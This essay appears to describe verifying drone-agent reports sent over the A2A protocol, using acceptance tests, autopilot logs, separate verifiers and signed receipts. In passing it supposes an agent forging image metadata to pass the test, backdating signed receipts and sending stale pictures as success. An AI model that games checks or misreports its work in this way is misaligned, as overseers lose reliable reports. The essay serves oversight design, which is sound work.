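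### How an A2A extension carries the added fields

A2A has no field for a height limit or a set of coordinates, but an extension can supply them. An extension is a published addition to the protocol, identified by a web address. According to A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A*, anyone can define one. The two sides would use it as follows:

1. The drone agent lists the extension's address in its agent card.
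2. The planning agent names that address in a header on its request.
3. The drone agent activates the extension and should name it in the same header of its reply.
4. Both sides put the added fields in "metadata", an open-ended set of labeled values that A2A allows on requests, messages and artifacts.

An extension can't add fields to A2A's core data structures or new values to its list of states. A2A Protocol describes extensions that add states, but because of this limit, they have to keep an existing state and mark the difference in metadata. In its example, an agent marks "working" as "generating-image". The drone extension could likewise mark "input required" as "readback" and "working" as "will comply". A display that ignores the metadata would show only "input required" or "working".

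An agent can declare an extension "required" in its card. A client must then understand and follow the extension, and the agent should refuse a request that doesn't activate it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is stricter and requires the agent to return an ExtensionSupportRequiredError.

Marking an extension "required" puts the obligation on the client, so the headquarters can't use it to force a readback. An agent may also ignore a requested extension that it doesn't support. It would then treat the order as an ordinary message and could send the drone off immediately. The planning agent should check the card before it sends any order. It should also look for the extension in the first reply, but if the extension is missing, the drone may already be moving.

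The extension's definition should also specify the units. A2A Protocol requires a new address for any change that breaks existing programs, and an agent must not fall back to a version other than the one requested. If a later version gave heights in feet, those rules would keep an agent from reading 300 meters as 300 feet.

### An acceptance test in the order

The planning agent also needs to know what would count as a finished job. The headquarters can write this into the order as a short test:

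- At least one image shows the whole deck of the bridge.
- The camera took it between 12:40 and 14:00.
- The drone was within one kilometer of the bridge and inside its limits at the time.
- The original image file reaches the headquarters by 14:10.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), which proposes a format for signed records, describes physical completion as something a witness observes against a criterion fixed before the action. Fixing the criterion beforehand keeps either side from adjusting it to fit the picture that comes back.

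The planning agent can then treat "completed" as a signal to run the test. Datalite's *A2A Agent Task*, the documentation for a workflow product, describes software that does this. When a remote agent reports completion, the software checks the type, size, checksum and structure of the artifacts before the process moves on. A2A lets a client list the file types it accepts but only recommends that agents follow the list, so the planning agent still has to check what arrives. It should record "reported complete" and "accepted" separately.

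The test defines what the headquarters must check to establish "carried out", but it does not supply the evidence. Any program can rewrite the time and position stored in an image file, so an agent that has read the test could set them to values that pass.

A strict test can also reject useful work. If fog hides half the deck at 13:55, the drone has failed the test, but its picture may still show that the approach road is under water. The order should ask for the best available image even when the agent reports "failed".

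### Reading the autopilot and the camera directly

An agent's own log is weak evidence because "the same software that produced the actions also produces the evidence" (Dembowski, 2026, *AgentLedger PoB*). The headquarters can instead read the autopilot's log and the camera's image store through its own read-only connection.

Suppose the autopilot records the drone's position every second, and the camera records each time it takes a picture. The planning agent could take three readings:

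| Time | What it reads | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 12:50 | The route loaded in the autopilot | The agent read back the right bridge but loaded the wrong coordinates |
| 13:15 | The drone's position | The drone never left the junction |
| 13:38 | The position log, camera record and original image | The agent sent an old picture, or one taken somewhere else |

If the image is stamped 13:26, the log should show the drone near the bridge at 13:26. The file the agent sent should also have the same checksum as the original in the image store. An agent without write access to either system would find it hard to produce false evidence that passed both checks. But an agent that can change the drone's route may also have access to the computer that stores the drone's log, so the integrator should check for that access first.

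These readings let the user check "carried out", within the limits of the equipment. If the camera's clock may be off by two minutes, an image stamped 13:26 meets the deadline, but one stamped 13:59 might have been taken too late. The position in the image and the position in the log may come from the same satellite receiver, in which case a false signal would give both the same wrong position. A radar track or a landmark in the picture could reveal the error.

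A position log also doesn't show what the camera saw, since the drone could be in the right place with its camera pointing at the far bank. Toraman writes more generally that "motor or controller telemetry alone is not an observation of the object."

Links may also fail. A drone that loses contact at 13:10 might store its log and pictures until it lands at 15:00. The headquarters would then receive the evidence an hour too late.

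### A separate verifier

The headquarters needs a person or program to look at the picture itself. This verifier should receive the original image from the image store and reference pictures of both bridges. It should not receive the drone agent's report, because the model judges in Advani's study tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence. The question "Which of these bridges is this, if either?" is also better than "Is this Mill Bridge?"

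A language model that can read images could serve as the verifier and answer within seconds, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. As an illustration, suppose the drone photographs the wrong bridge in 50 of 1,000 orders, and the verifier normally passes 10 percent of wrong pictures. If the verifier's errors are independent of the agent's, five wrong pictures get through. But the agent may choose the wrong bridge mainly when two bridges look alike, and those pictures are also the hardest for the verifier to judge. If it passes 60 percent of the 50 wrong pictures as a result, 30 get through.

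Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap in errors, though both models could have learned from the same mislabeled pictures. The headquarters can measure the problem by mixing pictures already known to show similar bridges into the verifier's work and counting how many it passes.

A human analyst can answer a harder question, such as whether the deck looks strong enough for a loaded truck. The answer gives the headquarters some evidence about the intended effect, which was to learn whether the trucks can cross. But even a good analyst can't see a crack under the deck, so someone may have to inspect the bridge on foot.

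The analyst's review also takes time. If it takes ten minutes, the answer is ready by 13:48 for a photograph that arrives at 13:38, but not until 14:06 for one that arrives at 13:56. The order should specify whether 14:00 is the deadline for the photograph or for the answer.

If the agent reports success but the verifier finds that the bridge was the wrong one, the display should show both findings. Toraman recommends treating such a conflict as a separate result and keeping both claims.

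### What a signed record adds

Suppose the drone crosses the river road, and a commander later asks who allowed it. Headquarters has a copy of the order in its database, but the drone unit could argue that someone at headquarters edited that copy afterwards. If the drone agent had signed a record of the order it received, the commander could check that record with the unit's public key.

Signing a statement doesn't make it true. If the agent signs "photographed Mill Bridge at 13:26" and the picture shows Old Mill Bridge, the signature proves only that the key holder made the claim. Signatures do make "received" and "accepted" easier to prove to an outsider, because the drone unit can't easily deny having sent a signed receipt or a signed "will comply".

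Developers can already add signatures to A2A. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes software that signs a record of every A2A message it sends or receives. Each record covers the task identifier, the direction, the state, a sequence number and a hash of the message, which works like a checksum. Socket lists a software package that attaches signed receipts to an A2A task status.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has received many proposals for a common format. Several build on an architecture called SCITT, in which a separate service logs signed statements and returns proof that it has registered each one. The IETF published the architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026. In November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related drafts separately from the working group's own documents. An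 individual can submit such a draft without the group's approval, and each version expires after at most six months.

Some of the proposals create a record before the agent acts. In Nelson's *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (2026), the user signs the limits of the job and a time window. The officer could sign the drone's height limit and the 14:00 deadline. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) ties a signed permit to the exact bytes of one request, so a permit for a flight to Mill Bridge would not match a request with Old Mill Bridge's coordinates.

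Other proposals record decisions and actions. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) covers whether a system let an agent use a tool. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) covers what an agent did, including cases where something stopped it. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) covers whether a call succeeded and how long it took, and lets the caller sign the same record. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs each record and an independent custodian registers it.

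A party that holds its own records could still delete an awkward one. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) addresses this with a hash chain, in which each record contains a hash of the one before it. If the drone unit removed its 13:10 record, the hash in the next record would not match the record now before it. Anyone with the records and the signer's public key can check this chain without a network connection, which would help a unit with a broken link. Toraman also uses a chain, but warns that it doesn't reveal records removed from the end. The headquarters should therefore save each record as it arrives.

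| Proposal | What a valid record shows | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson | The user signed these limits | Individual draft. The June version expires on December 15 |
| Munoz | A policy check allowed, refused or questioned this exact request | Individual draft, revised in November |
| Farley | A system recorded this access decision | Individual draft. The August version expires on March 2, 2027 |
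| Mih | The signer recorded this action, or that something stopped it | Individual draft, revised in September |
| xkumakichi | The signer recorded this call and its outcome, and the caller may have signed too | Individual draft. The June version expires on December 21 |
| Emirdag | The operator signed this record, and a custodian registered it | Individual draft, revised in October |
| Sahu | The signer issued these records, and nobody has since changed their content or order | Individual draft. The August version expires on February 17, 2027 |
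| Toraman | The issuer signed this account of an action, and nobody has altered it | Individual draft. The August version expires on February 16, 2027 |

An integrator could try any of these formats in a pilot, but writing one into a long contract before the field settles would be risky.

Toraman is the most explicit about what a receipt doesn't prove. Its "EXECUTED" verdict means that the system sent or attempted the action, but doesn't show that the drone's controller accepted the command or that the drone flew. The signer also chooses the time on the receipt, so an agent could sign at 14:20 and write 13:40. The time of arrival is better evidence, because a receipt that reaches the headquarters at 13:45 must have existed by then. No one has published a repeatable demonstration of registering these receipts with an outside log.

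Payments have a stronger arrangement because a party other than the shopping agent knows the outcome and confirms it. Under AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, the merchant's payment processor must return a signed receipt after it accepts or rejects a payment. A drone system could copy this by having the image store sign a receipt for the file it holds.

The protocol also uses signed "mandates", which Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes as credentials that record what a user has authorized an agent to do. A user who won't be present can approve constraints in advance, and the agent later completes a specific purchase within them. An officer going off duty could similarly authorize the agent to photograph three named bridges before 14:00, in whatever order it chooses.

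The AP2 extension for A2A was labeled version 0.1-alpha. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, whose payments working group will review and develop it. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the announcement to April 28, 2026. AP2 covers purchases, so an integrator would have to write separate rules for drones.

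### Treating silence as an unknown outcome

The headquarters also has to decide what to do if it hears nothing. The drone may have taken the picture but be unable to transmit it, so the planning agent should record the outcome as "unknown" and must not treat it as failure or success.

Toraman separates several results that a display could easily merge. If no image has arrived by 14:10, the headquarters has received no acceptable evidence, which is different from receiving evidence that the drone failed. If the image is stamped 13:59 and the camera's clock may be two minutes off, the evidence is inconclusive.

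Timers should run out while the headquarters can still act. Suppose a replacement drone needs 40 minutes to launch, reach the bridge and take a picture. The duty officer has to send it by 13:20, so a timer set for 14:00 would be too late. The 13:15 position reading leaves five minutes to decide. If that reading fails too, the officer might send the replacement at a different height, because the first drone could still be near the bridge.

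Datalite limits the time for each call separately from the time for the whole job, so a lookup that times out doesn't count as a failed task. Each call gets 30 seconds, and the job has its own deadline unless someone has explicitly chosen to wait indefinitely. Datalite looks up a task after 2, 5 and 10 seconds, then every 30 seconds until the task changes or ends.

The order should also specify what the drone does if it loses its link, such as finishing the job before returning or turning back immediately. If headquarters knows which rule the autopilot follows, it can better guess what the drone is doing while the link is down.

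Integrators also need a rule for a success reported after a job is cancelled. Datalite's product records a late "completed" from the remote agent but doesn't let it restart the process. If the headquarters gives up on Mill Bridge at 14:10 and sends the trucks by another road, a picture that arrives at 14:25 should not automatically turn them around, though the duty officer may still want to see it.

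### Sending the same order twice on purpose

If the connection fails at 12:40, before any task identifier arrives, the planning agent has to send the order again. A2A doesn't require the drone agent to recognize the repeat, so the integrator should find out beforehand how this agent handles repeated orders.

Datalite won't use a remote agent until it has passed a trial with repeated messages, even if the agent's description claims that it handles them. For the drone agent, the trial could go like this:

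1. Connect the agent to a flight simulator in place of the drone.
2. Send an order and discard the reply, as if the link had failed.
3. Send the identical message again, with the same message identifier, context identifier and content.
4. Count the flights in the simulator.

The count has to come from the simulator because the agent could return one task identifier and still load the route twice. A thorough tester would also, in separate trials, restart the agent between the two messages, send both at once, and wait an hour before repeating one. An agent that keeps message identifiers only in memory might pass the simple trial and fail after a restart. The tester should then send a new order with the same wording and a new identifier, because an agent that ignores the new order would miss a genuine request for a second photograph.

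If an agent has passed the trial, a planning agent that doesn't know whether its order was received can repeat the message until it gets a reply, with less risk of causing a second flight. It has to repeat the stored message exactly, because a new identifier would make it a new order. If the agent hasn't passed, Datalite's software stops and asks a person to review any order that may not have been received.

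The result applies only to the version the integrator tested. Datalite requires another trial after any change that affects how orders go out, and saves a hash of the agent card used for each job. Neither measure would reveal a software update behind an unchanged card, so the contract should require the drone unit to announce updates.

### When a self-report is enough

These measures take up time, bandwidth and people's attention, and many orders don't justify them. A self-report is enough when someone will notice a failure before it does much harm and nobody will act on the report in a way that is hard to reverse.

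| Order | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Find last month's pictures of Mill Bridge | A self-report, because the analyst will open the pictures anyway |
| Photograph the riverbank this week for a map update | A self-report, because a missed picture costs little and the map team will notice |
| Photograph Mill Bridge before the trucks leave | A readback, direct readings and a separate look at the picture |
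| Drop medical supplies at a field site | All of these, a duplicate-message trial and confirmation from the people at the site |

A rough calculation can help with cases in between. Suppose a false report would set a team back four hours, or 240 minutes, and one report in 20 is false. If the team accepts every report without a check, it loses an average of 12 minutes per order. A ten-minute check that catches every false report is just worth doing. If only one report in 100 is false, the average loss falls to 2.4 minutes, and the same check takes more time than it saves.

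Averages are a poor guide when one failure could kill someone. They also leave out the deadline. At 13:56, another ten minutes of checking may make the answer too late to use. In that case, the duty officer could rely on the automatic readings, send the trucks toward the bridge, and have the drivers stop short of it until the analyst has examined the picture.
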